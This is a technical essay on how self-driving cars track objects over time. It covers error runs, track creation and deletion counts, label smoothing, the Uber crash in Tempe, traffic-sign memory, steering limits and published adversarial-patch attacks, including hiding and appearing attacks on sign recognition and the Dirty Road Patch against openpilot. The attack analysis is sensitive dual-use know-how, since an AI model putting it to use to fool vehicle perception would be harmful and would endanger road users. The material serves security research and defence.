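### Errors that last

Independence is a poor assumption for video, because consecutive frames are nearly the same image. At 35 mph, a stop sign 40 metres away grows by only about 1.3% from one frame to the next. If the detector misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Glare lasts until the angle changes, a parked van blocks the view until the car has passed it, and an unusually shaped vehicle may confuse the detector as long as it is in view.

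Wang and colleagues averaged the 71.2% miss rate over nine ranges of distance, and hardly any range comes close to that average. The detector, YOLOv2, missed the altered sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. At these rates, the probability of missing six given frames in a row is 100% beyond 25 metres and, if errors within the range are independent, one in a million between 5 and 10 metres, rather than the 13% calculated from the average.

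Most of those misses would have happened without the attack. YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either, and averaging the results for that sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66%. An attack's overall success rate can therefore be high mainly because the detector has a short range.

A two-state Markov model is a simple way to include runs of errors. In each frame the object is either detected or missed, and the probability of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss. If *m* is the share of frames that the detector misses and *L* is the average length of a run of misses, the probability that it misses *n* given frames in a row is

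$$P = m\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{n-1}$$

The miss rate is 71.2% throughout the table, and only the average run of misses changes. The two longer runs are assumptions, because Wang and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the sign but not how long each run of misses lasted.

| Average run of misses | Chance of missing 6 given frames | Chance of missing 60 given frames |
|---|---|---|
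| 3.5 frames (independent errors) | 13% | 1.4 in a billion |
| 15 frames (0.5 seconds) | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30 frames (1 second) | 60% | 9.6% |

With half-second runs, the chance of losing a track with D = 60 rises from about one in a billion to about one in 80, although the detector misses no more frames than before. Runs also lower the success rate a pattern needs. If a pattern worked for ten seconds at a time on average, an overall success rate of only 61% would give it an even chance of hiding an object for 60 given frames.

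False detections behave the same way. With independent errors and a rate of 2%, nearly all of them last a single frame. If they last three frames on average, a false track passes H = 6 about every 38 seconds rather than once in 17 years. Real rates depend on the detector and the road, and a real tracker would also require each false detection to lie near the position it predicts. A shadow or a poster easily meets that condition because it stays in one place.

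A faster camera does not necessarily help, because the extra frames can repeat the same error. Suppose a reflection produces a false object for 0.15 seconds. At 30 frames a second, it appears in four or five frames and fails to reach H = 6, but at 60 it appears in nine and passes. If engineers increase the frame rate, they have to raise the counts in proportion, as the research rule does.

### What the counts cost

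A large H delays the response to real objects. If the detector finds a pedestrian in every frame, H = 6 delays the response by only five frames, in which the car travels 2.6 metres. Missed detections make the delay much longer, because each one restarts the count. With independent errors and a detection rate of 80%, six consecutive detections take 14 frames on average, or about 7 metres of travel. At 50% they take 126 frames, which is more than four seconds and 66 metres. With H = 3, the average wait at 50% is 14 frames, and it would be 6 frames if the three detections didn't have to be consecutive.

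This gives an attacker an easier option than deleting a track. The 98% figure applies to an object that the car is already tracking. If the car has no track yet, a pattern only has to interrupt each run of detections before it reaches H, and a pattern that works in half of all frames may do this for several seconds. The creation count makes the system more resistant to appearing attacks but more vulnerable to hiding attacks on new objects.

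The redesigned stop signs from Wang and colleagues probably kept the tracker from ever creating a track. With one of them, YOLOv5 missed the sign in at least 93% of frames between 45 and 20 metres. In the simulator, this made the car run the sign even with D = 40, which is 2 seconds at 20 frames a second. At 35 mph the car covers those 25 metres in 1.6 seconds, so an existing track would have survived.

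A large D has the opposite drawback, because the tracker keeps tracks for objects that have gone. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.5 metres per second and stops behind a parked van. The detector loses sight of her, but her track keeps moving at her last estimated speed. With D = 6, it advances 0.3 metres before the tracker deletes it. With D = 60, it advances 3 metres, possibly into the car's lane, and the car may brake for her although she is still standing on the kerb. Kocamaz names leftover tracks from objects that have moved out of the scene as the main cause of false braking.

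A track also becomes less accurate the longer it goes without a detection. With the uncertainties from the earlier example of the car ahead, the typical position error grows from 20 centimetres to 35 centimetres after 0.2 seconds without a detection, and to 2.1 metres after 2 seconds, even without process noise. By then the track is still evidence that a car was recently there, but it is too imprecise for the planner to determine which lane the car is in.

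Deleting the track too early is also harmful, because the tracker discards the estimated velocity and the object has to pass the creation count again when the detector finds it. With Apollo's listed values, after a gap of 6 frames, the object must be detected in at least 4 frames before the planner receives it again.

Engineers can ease these trade-offs by letting only some sensors start new tracks. Autoware accepts up to 12 streams of detections and has a setting for each that determines whether it can start tracks. A sensor that often reports false objects can therefore update existing tracks without creating new ones. However, an object that only this sensor detects never gets a track.

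### Using weak detections

The counts record whether a frame has a detection, but not the detection's confidence score. Many trackers discard every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.5. If glare lowers a tracked car's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the tracker counts a miss even though the detector found the car in the right place.

ByteTrack, a widely used tracker from 2022, keeps these weaker boxes for a second round of matching. It first matches the high-scoring detections to all tracks, then tries to match the unmatched tracks to the low-scoring detections. A weak detection can continue an existing track and reset its count of misses, but it cannot start a new track. ByteTrack discards the weak boxes that match nothing, so most false detections with low scores have no effect. WATonomous' *Multi-Object Tracking*, part of a student team's self-driving software, uses a version of ByteTrack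 modified for three-dimensional boxes.

This should make it harder for an attack to hide a tracked object. The perturbation must either push the detection score below the lower limit, not just below the usual threshold, or move the box away from the prediction. Objects without a track don't benefit, because a new track still needs high-scoring detections. The second round can also wrongly prolong the track of an object that has left, if a weak false box lies where the tracker expects that object.

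Another way to bridge missed detections is to pick out distinctive points on an object and search for them in the next frame, as in the NVIDIA tracker that Kocamaz describes. He reports that the tracker still works well when the detector runs on only one frame in three. Such a tracker might keep following a stop sign that an adversarial pattern hides from the detector, because the pattern provides distinctive points to follow. However, *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* warns that this kind of tracker may also follow a false alarm in the background with consistently high confidence. The paper's method checks how often a detection has overlapped the track in recent frames and treats the object as lost if this happens too rarely. This filters out most false objects, but it makes the track dependent on the detector again.

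## Class labels over time and the memory for traffic signs

A tracker can correct a wrong label by combining the detector's classifications from several frames. Some cars also keep a detected traffic sign in memory until they have passed it.

### Voting and Bayesian updates

The simplest method is a majority vote over the most recent frames. Suppose the detector labels a pedestrian correctly in four of five frames but labels her a cyclist in the third. The vote is never closer than two to one, so the track's label stays "pedestrian" throughout. If the detector mislabels her in 20% of frames and the errors are independent, the majority of five frames is wrong only 5.8% of the time, and the majority of 15 frames only 0.4% of the time. But a longer vote takes longer to correct a label that was wrong from the start. With 15 frames, the detector must label her correctly eight times before the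 vote changes, and at 35 mph the car travels about 4 metres in that time.

A vote gives every label the same weight. A recursive Bayesian update instead keeps a probability for each class and revises it with each new detection:

$$P(c \mid z_{1:k}) = \frac{P(z_k \mid c)\,P(c \mid z_{1:k-1})}{\sum_{c'} P(z_k \mid c')\,P(c' \mid z_{1:k-1})}$$

Here *c* is a class, z<sub>k</sub> is the detector's output in frame *k*, and z<sub>1:k</sub> is all outputs up to and including that frame. P(z<sub>k</sub> | c) is the probability of output z<sub>k</sub> if the object belongs to class *c*. The tracker needs to store only the latest class probabilities, because they already contain the information from earlier frames.

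With two classes, the calculation is easier in odds. Suppose "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are equally likely at first, and the detector labels both correctly 80% of the time. Each "pedestrian" label multiplies the odds in favour of a pedestrian by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each "cyclist" label divides them by 4. After five frames, with four "pedestrian" labels and one "cyclist" label, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98%.

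The result can be very different if the tracker also uses the detector's confidence scores. Suppose the four correct labels have a score of 0.7, perhaps because the pedestrian is far away, and the wrong one has a score of 0.99. If the tracker treats these scores as probabilities, each correct label multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3, while the wrong one divides them by 99.

| Frame | Detector's label | Vote | Pedestrian, labels 80% reliable | Pedestrian, wrong label scores 0.99 | Pedestrian, scores capped at 0.9 |
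|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | 1–0 | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 2–0 | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | Cyclist | 2–1 | 80% | 5% | 38% |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 3–1 | 94% | 11% | 59% |
| 5 | Pedestrian | 4–1 | 98% | 23% | 77% |

A single confident error outweighs four correct labels, and six would be needed to cancel it. That much weight would be reasonable if the detector were wrong in only one of 100 cases in which it reports 0.99. If it is wrong in one of ten, the label should divide the odds by only 9. For this reason, the scores in the last column are capped at 0.9. The track's label is then wrong for one frame and recovers in the next.

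High scores are even less trustworthy when an attacker has chosen the error. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) built such attacks to test a defence in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. They searched for patterns that raised the score of the false class above that of every other class. They required a larger margin for road tests because conditions there are less stable than in simulation. A tracker that gives more weight to confident labels would therefore give more weight to the false labels these attacks produce.

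Both methods also assume that each frame provides new evidence. If a shadow makes the detector label the pedestrian a cyclist in five consecutive frames, the 80% detector's odds reach 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong class, although the five frames contain hardly more information than one. After two seconds of wrong labels at 30 frames a second, the update needs another two seconds of correct ones to return to even odds. Engineers can shorten this recovery by capping each class's probability at, say, 99%. Four contrary labels are then enough to change the track's label, which also means that an attacker needs only four frames.

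### The crash in Tempe

To smooth a label, the tracker must recognise that the old and new labels belong to the same object. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph when it first detected her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a timed record of the labels the system gave her.

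The system combined data from radar, LiDAR and cameras, and labelled objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal. For example, the system generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

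| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
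| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The first label came from the radar and the others from the LiDAR. A single position contains no information about speed, so after most label changes the system predicted the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build a new history, the system combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted she would travel along the left lane. It never predicted she would continue across the road.

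The system had been detecting her for 4.4 seconds when it recognised an emergency. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 6 metres in that time, so a continuous record of her positions should have shown steady sideways movement. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, and it needed about 40 metres to stop within the system's braking limits. The system also withheld braking for the next second, as designed. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

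Majority voting would not have solved the problem, because the system never labelled her a pedestrian. A vote might have settled on "vehicle", which would have preserved her history, but the system would still have predicted that she would follow the lane. The design error was to make an object's history depend on its label. An object's measured position and velocity don't depend on its label, so the tracker can keep them when the label changes.

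Uber later made this change. According to the NTSB, the revised system uses all of an object's previous positions even after a new classification, and it accounts for pedestrians who may cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision. The software included several changes and also labelled her correctly, so the result does not show how much the preserved history would have helped by itself.

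The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The changing labels were not the official cause, but the NTSB did find that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

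Nobody attacked the car in Tempe, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that someone could cause the same kind of failure on purpose. In that experiment, half a second of false "motorcycle" labels erased a car's history. Each change of label can do damage, so an attacker would not need to make the detector settle on one false label.

### Cars that remember signs

Traffic signs don't move, and they apply even when the camera can't see them. A truck may hide a stop sign for several seconds, but the car must still stop. It is therefore better for a tracker to store the sign's type and location until the car has driven past it than to delete the sign after a fixed number of missed frames.

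Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found this design, which they call spatial memorization, in commercial cars. The lead researcher also led the simulated stop-sign tests discussed earlier. The team borrowed or rented four cars and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars exactly, but they are among five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Of the four cars, labelled C1 to C4, C1 recognises only stop signs, C2 recognises stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits.

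To test the memory, the researchers parked each car and showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit in every run, even when the sign had been visible for one second and hidden for 60. The limit appeared only as the car passed the sign's former position, which shows that the car had stored the sign's location as well as its type. C1 never displayed the limit, though it may have a memory shorter than 20 seconds, the shortest gap in the test.

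In terms of the counts H and D, such a car needs at most a second of detections to create a record of the sign, and it never deletes the record because of missed frames. According to Wang and colleagues, the memory of ordinary object tracking lasts no more than about three seconds.

They also tested whether printed patterns could hide signs from these cars. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, known as RP₂, SIB and FTE, and designed each pattern on two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, without access to the cars' own networks. With five pairs of car and sign type, this made 30 combinations, and they drove each three times. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant the car did not display it at any time before passing it.

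The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign recognition, one with an RP₂ pattern designed on Faster R-CNN and the other with a SIB pattern designed on YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks. The reported rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed against every car, while RP₂ had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

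### Hiding at every moment, appearing at one

A sign memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and one detection is enough for it to remember the sign. A hiding attack must succeed all five times, so if it succeeds 90% of the time at each chance, it hides the sign in 0.9⁵ = 59% of approaches. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so even a 10% success rate at each chance produces a false sign in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of approaches. If both attacks succeed half the time at each chance, the real sign disappears in 3% of approaches and the false one appears in 97%.

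Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures of system-level success. They divide the distance *d* from which the car can detect the sign into *n* equal ranges, and measure the average success rate per frame in each range. For hiding attacks this rate is f<sub>HA</sub>, and for appearing attacks it is f<sub>AA</sub>. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to store a sign, the approach contains d/(vt) moments, and each range contains an equal share of them:

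$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{HA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{AA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

SysHA is the probability that the sign stays hidden at every moment, and SysAA is the probability that a false sign appears at least once. An average success rate over all distances can't replace either measure. An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average success rate of 50%, but its SysHA is 0% if it hides a real sign, and its SysAA is 100% if it creates a false one.

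The researchers applied SysHA to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs at up to 30 metres and giving the attacker full knowledge of the detectors. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

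A hiding attack can fail overall if it is weak at just one range of distances. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would almost certainly have stored it. Across six unfamiliar detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% per frame and 12.6% by SysHA.

For appearing attacks, success per frame understates the effect on the whole system. The appearing version of SIB reached a SysAA of 87.6% on the known detector and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding version, even though the hiding version had the higher success per frame. The memory also leaves attackers little to gain from a more elaborate false sign. One published refinement, which combines a long-range pattern with a short-range one, raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

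These percentages depend on assumptions that the measurements don't settle. The tests on real cars show that a sign can be stored within one second, but not how much sooner. With the success rates measured for RP₂ and a speed of 35 mph, SysHA is 20% if the car needs a full second and 4% if it needs half a second. The formulas also treat the moments as independent. If one patch of sunlight determines whether a pattern works throughout the approach, the five moments count as one, the rates of 59% and 41% become 90% and 10%, and the asymmetry disappears. Real approaches probably fall between these two cases, so the formulas tend to underestimate the success of hiding attacks and overestimate that of appearing attacks.

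The memory can also preserve the wrong type of sign, for instance if a pattern makes the detector read a 25 mph limit as 45. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that the outcome depends on whether a later label replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, the system keeps the first label, assigned when the sign was farthest away and smallest in the image. If it does, the system uses the last label before the car reaches the sign, so one error at close range can overwrite several correct readings. A vote over all the stored labels would prevent a single first or last reading from determining the result, but a pattern that fools the detector during most of the approach would still produce the wrong label.

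### Whether the memory explains the failed attacks

Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason why 28 combinations failed, but their results on cars don't establish this. C1 showed no such memory and still resisted all six combinations tested on it. The only car that the attacks fooled, C2, had the memory, so the memory was neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting these attacks. A simpler explanation is that patterns designed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN often do not work on the networks in commercial cars. Repeating the test with the memory switched off would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the researchers could not do this.

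The number of runs also limits the evidence. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, so three failures for any single combination rule out only a very effective attack. The researchers consider different results unlikely, because no combination gave mixed results and every approach gave the car many chances to detect the sign. The low overall rate is more reliable than any one combination's result because it is based on 90 runs.

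All runs took place on the roof of a parking structure at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign, so each approach lasted about 22 seconds. If a car needs one second to store a sign, a hiding attack must succeed about 22 times in a row, and an attack with a 90% chance of success each time would do so only 10% of the time. At 35 mph the approach would take about 3 seconds, and the same attack would succeed 73% of the time. The tests may therefore overstate how well cars with a memory resist hiding attacks at normal speeds. The low test speed also makes the two successes against C2 more worrying, because those patterns apparently kept the car from recognising the sign during the whole approach.

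The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all cars sold by the five possible brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four. They measured what the car displayed to the driver, not whether it braked, and they tried only hiding attacks on the cars. The evidence that appearing attacks are easier comes from the formulas and openly available detectors. The memory test supports this claim indirectly, because three cars stored a sign after it was in view for one second and kept it for a minute. They would probably also have kept a false sign that passed the detector for that long.

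### Comparing the label with the motion

Voting and memory use only the labels, so they cannot correct a label that is wrong in every frame. The object's motion can provide independent evidence. If the detector labels the vehicle ahead a "person" while both vehicles travel at 40 mph, the label is almost certainly wrong, even if it appears in every frame.

Man and colleagues built PercepGuard, a check based on this principle. For each track, PercepGuard feeds the centre, height and width of the object's box in every frame to a recurrent neural network, which processes the frames in order and retains information from earlier ones. The network uses these numbers to estimate whether the object is, for example, a car, a pedestrian or a bicycle. Pedestrians usually have tall, narrow boxes that move slowly, whereas cars have wider boxes that move differently. If the estimate differs from the detector's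 label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Because it uses only the boxes and not the pixels, it doesn't depend on how an attacker produced the false label.

On BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, the check needed about five frames and wrongly raised an alarm for 5% of objects. A street with 20 tracked objects would produce one false alarm on average, which is too many if each one triggers hard braking. The videos contain only five frames a second, so the five frames covered 0.8 seconds of movement, not the 0.17 seconds that Man and colleagues give based on 30 frames a second. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so the check may need more than five frames to recognise it at that frame rate.

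The researchers then simulated patches that made the detector label a car as a person. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of the false labels when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew how it worked could also make the car's box tall and narrow, like a person's. PercepGuard then detected 98.7% of attacks with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, but 85.7% with patches of 60 by 60, which were large enough to cover the back of most cars in the 416-by-416-pixel images. The detection rate fell to 42.4% if the attacker could project a pattern onto most of the scene.

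To make evasion harder, the researchers also gave the network the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to the car. An attacker can make a car's box look like a person's, but a "person" who stays directly ahead of a fast-moving car remains implausible. With these inputs, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of attacks in the driving simulator CARLA when the attacker knew about the defense and could manipulate only the camera. The rate was 97.9% if the attacker also falsified the LiDAR data, 85.3% if they falsified the speed sensor's data instead, and 72.7% if they falsified both.

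The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% does not isolate the effect of the speed data, because the lower figure comes from real videos and the higher one from simulation. False alarms were also more frequent in the simulator, at about 8%. The drop when the attacker falsifies the speed sensor is better evidence, since all of those tests used the same simulated data. It suggests the check relies heavily on the car's own speed.

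In road tests, the team displayed images on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a vehicle, or projected them onto the vehicle, and followed it in a second car. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It detected every optimised patch, including those from an attacker who knew about the check, but these patches were the small size that had also rarely succeeded in simulation. On the road, the patches also made the detector's boxes jump around, which made the false labels easier to detect.

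Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two single-frame checks and tried two ways of combining those checks' results over time. Measuring the share of suspicious frames worked better than measuring the longest unbroken run of them. An attack that occasionally fails interrupts a run but hardly changes the share, which is a reason to use voting rather than strict consecutive counts when a tracker must detect persistent errors.

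A later defence, *VOGUES*, reconstructs the components of an object separately from the detector and tracker, and checks whether they behave consistently over time. It detected 96.8% of attacks on average and raised false alarms in 3.3% of cases. An attacker who knew about it needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking.

Motion checks also depend on how much history the tracker keeps. If a system discards an object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did, a check that needs five frames may never get them. Motion checks also can't detect a hidden object, because it has no box to examine. They can expose a false stop sign on the back of a moving truck, as PercepGuard did in every road test with stop-sign images, because real stop signs stay in one place. But a false sign on a roadside post moves through the image exactly as a real one would,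 so a motion check won't flag it.

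## Limits on steering and braking

Tracking, voting and sign memory all act on what the car perceives. If an error gets past them, the car's software still limits how quickly the car can act on it. Whatever the detector reports, the software caps the steering angle or torque, how fast either can change, and the car's sideways acceleration. These caps make a wrong steering command harmless if it lasts a frame or two, but not if it lasts half a second. Braking is harder to limit this way, because a car that needs to brake hard has to do so immediately.

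### Which limits apply to which cars

The same steering angle has a much stronger effect at high speed. Engineers often approximate a car with the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. For small steering angles, the sideways acceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2\,\delta}{L}$$

where *v* is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians and *L* the distance between the axles. If the axles are 2.7 metres apart, turning the front wheels by one degree produces 1.6 m/s² at 35 mph and 5.5 m/s² at 65 mph. A fixed cap on the angle that suits city streets would be far too loose for a highway. Regulators therefore limit the sideways (lateral) acceleration, along with the lateral jerk, which is the rate at which that acceleration changes. Some cars take torque commands instead of angles. Their engineers limit the torque and its rate of change,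 and may limit it further when it works against the driver's hands.

*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) covers systems that continuously assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer specifies the maximum lateral acceleration at which the system keeps the vehicle in its lane, which may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans or 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier trucks. The system's lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. The manufacturer must also design the system so that the driver can safely intervene at any time, and the regulation lists a lower steering output as one way to achieve this. These figures are from the original text, which entered into force in September 2024, and the United Nations (2025) has since given notice of amendments.

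Regulation 171 covers only driver assistance, so its figures do not apply to a driverless taxi. Lane-keeping functions approved under the older *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019), on steering equipment, stay under that regulation unless the manufacturer declares them part of a combined system. Regulation 79 has its own maximum for lateral acceleration, and such a cap can cause a car to leave its lane. In a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), the United Kingdom asked to let lane keeping exceed the maximum when the car could not otherwise hold its position, for example on a tightening curve. A later text superseded the proposal.

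A third regulation, number 157, covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives instead of the driver. According to the text reproduced by the industry information service MarkLines, the original version allowed this only up to 60 km/h (37 mph), on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars, follows the industry standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. Its documentation page *Safety* explains that the limits are meant to keep the car from changing its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. At the maximum the standards allow, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A separate layer of software restricts the steering messages that reach the car, and *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* stresses that this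 protection does not depend on the neural network. The car therefore turns only at the permitted rate, whatever steering angle a fooled network requests.

### How far a wrong command moves the car

Suppose a car is driving straight when its controller receives a wrong command to steer left as hard as the limits allow. If the jerk *j* stays at 5 m/s³, the lateral acceleration grows in proportion to time. The sideways speed then grows with the square of time and the displacement with the cube:

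$$a = j\,t, \qquad v_y = \frac{j\,t^2}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{j\,t^3}{6}$$

In 50 milliseconds, which is one frame of a camera that records 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.1 mm sideways. Each doubling of the time multiplies the displacement by eight until the acceleration reaches 3 m/s² at 0.6 seconds and stops growing. By then the car has moved 0.18 m and has a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. Over the next 0.4 seconds it moves another 0.9 × 0.4 + ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 0.60 m, for a total of 0.78 m after one second. After 20 frames, the car has therefore moved about 7,500 times as far as it did in the first frame.

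Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that a Toyota RAV4 in the centre of a 3.6-metre highway lane has 0.735 m between each mirror and the lane line. In a 2.7-metre local lane, it has 0.285 m. Under the two caps, the car would reach the line in 0.98 seconds in the highway lane and 0.70 seconds in the local lane.

The car keeps drifting after the error ends, so the displacement during the error understates its effect. At the end of the 50 milliseconds, the car still has a lateral acceleration of 0.25 m/s², which takes another 50 milliseconds to remove because of the jerk limit. The car is then moving sideways at 1.25 cm per second, and would continue at that speed if nothing corrected it. A lane-centring system does correct it, and if the system starts as soon as the error ends and uses its full permitted jerk, the car ends up 1.3 mm from its original line.

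For longer errors, the movement after the error matters more than the movement during it:

| Wrong command lasts | Movement while it lasts | Total movement before the car runs straight again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.1 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 0.2 seconds | 7 mm | 8 cm |
| 0.5 seconds | 10 cm | 1.25 m |
| 1 second | 78 cm | 4.8 m |

A wrong steering command that lasts half a second moves the car only 10 cm at first, but the system can then no longer keep it in a highway lane because the jerk limit also slows the correction. With these caps, the car can recover within its lane from a full-strength error of up to about 0.42 seconds on the highway (eight frames at 20 frames a second) and 0.31 seconds in the narrow local lane (six frames). A driver who takes over can correct more sharply because the caps apply only to the system.

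The calculation assumes that the jerk never exceeds 5 m/s³, which is stricter than Regulation 171. Because the regulation averages the jerk over half a second, it would allow the acceleration to jump by 2.5 m/s² at once and then stay there. A 50-millisecond error could then move the car 3 mm instead of 0.1 mm, and a one-second error could move it 1.3 m. Steering motors take time to turn the wheels, so real cars fall between the two cases. With the sudden jump, the car would move one metre in 0.88 seconds, close to openpilot's figure of 0.9.

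The cap applies to the total lateral acceleration, including what the car needs to follow the road, so a curve changes how far a wrong steering command can move the car off its path. With a cap of 3 m/s² in each direction, if the car is already turning left at 2 m/s², a wrong command can add only 1 m/s² to the left but can change the acceleration by 5 m/s² to the right.

### The Dirty Road Patch attack

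Sato and colleagues designed an attack that lasts long enough to get around the steering limits. It targets lane centring in openpilot, which used a lane detector released in December 2019. The attack uses a grey patch on the road with a pattern that resembles dirt. The real lane lines remain visible, but the network detects lines that bend to one side, and the controller steers along the middle of the false lane.

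In the version the researchers tested, the lane detector processed 20 frames a second and the steering control ran 100 times a second. Each control step could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees, or 1.25 degrees per camera frame. Even if a fooled frame produced a 90-degree steering command, a car traveling at 45 mph would move no more than 0.3 mm sideways before the next frame. The researchers concluded that fooling a single frame can hardly cause any damage, and that the patch has to bend the detected lane in successive frames while the steering angle builds up.

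The car's movement makes this harder because every change of course changes the camera's view of the patch. Sato and colleagues therefore applied the controller's steering decisions to a bicycle model with the dimensions of a RAV4, calculated where the car would be at the next frame, and shifted and rotated the recorded image to match. They repeated this for every frame and adjusted the pattern until the simulated car left its lane.

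The tests of the method used 40 short recordings of real drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. The simulated car left its lane within 2.5 seconds in 97.5% of the 80 cases with the least visible pattern, and in all 80 with each of two more visible ones. It took about 0.9 seconds on average, while a car steering as hard as possible from the start under the caps of the worked example would need an average of 0.84 seconds for the same mix of lanes. Those caps are not identical to openpilot's, but the comparison suggests that the patch kept the steering close to its limit most of the time.

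The steering limits made the attack harder. The researchers also designed patches without modelling how the car's own movement would change the view. With 36 metres of road, these patches succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with 100% for the full method. With 12 metres, they never succeeded, while the full method succeeded in 66% of cases. A pattern that makes the detected lane bend from only some positions probably cannot build up enough steering angle. The lane detector also carried information forward from earlier frames, yet the full method succeeded in at least 90% of cases against each of the three network versions tested.

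The 2.5-second driver reaction time comes from a California driving handbook, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to respond. It refers to braking, and a driver with hands on the wheel might feel the car pulling away sooner. Other drivers may take much longer. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that happened 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. The exact value makes little difference here, because even a driver who reacted in one second would usually be too late.

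Limits low enough to always give the driver 2.5 seconds would leave the car hardly able to steer. To stay within 0.735 m for that long, the car could not exceed a lateral acceleration of 0.24 m/s². At 65 mph, it could then not follow curves with a radius below about 3.6 km, compared with 280 m at a limit of 3 m/s². A general cap cannot separate a false lane from a real bend, because both require the same steering.

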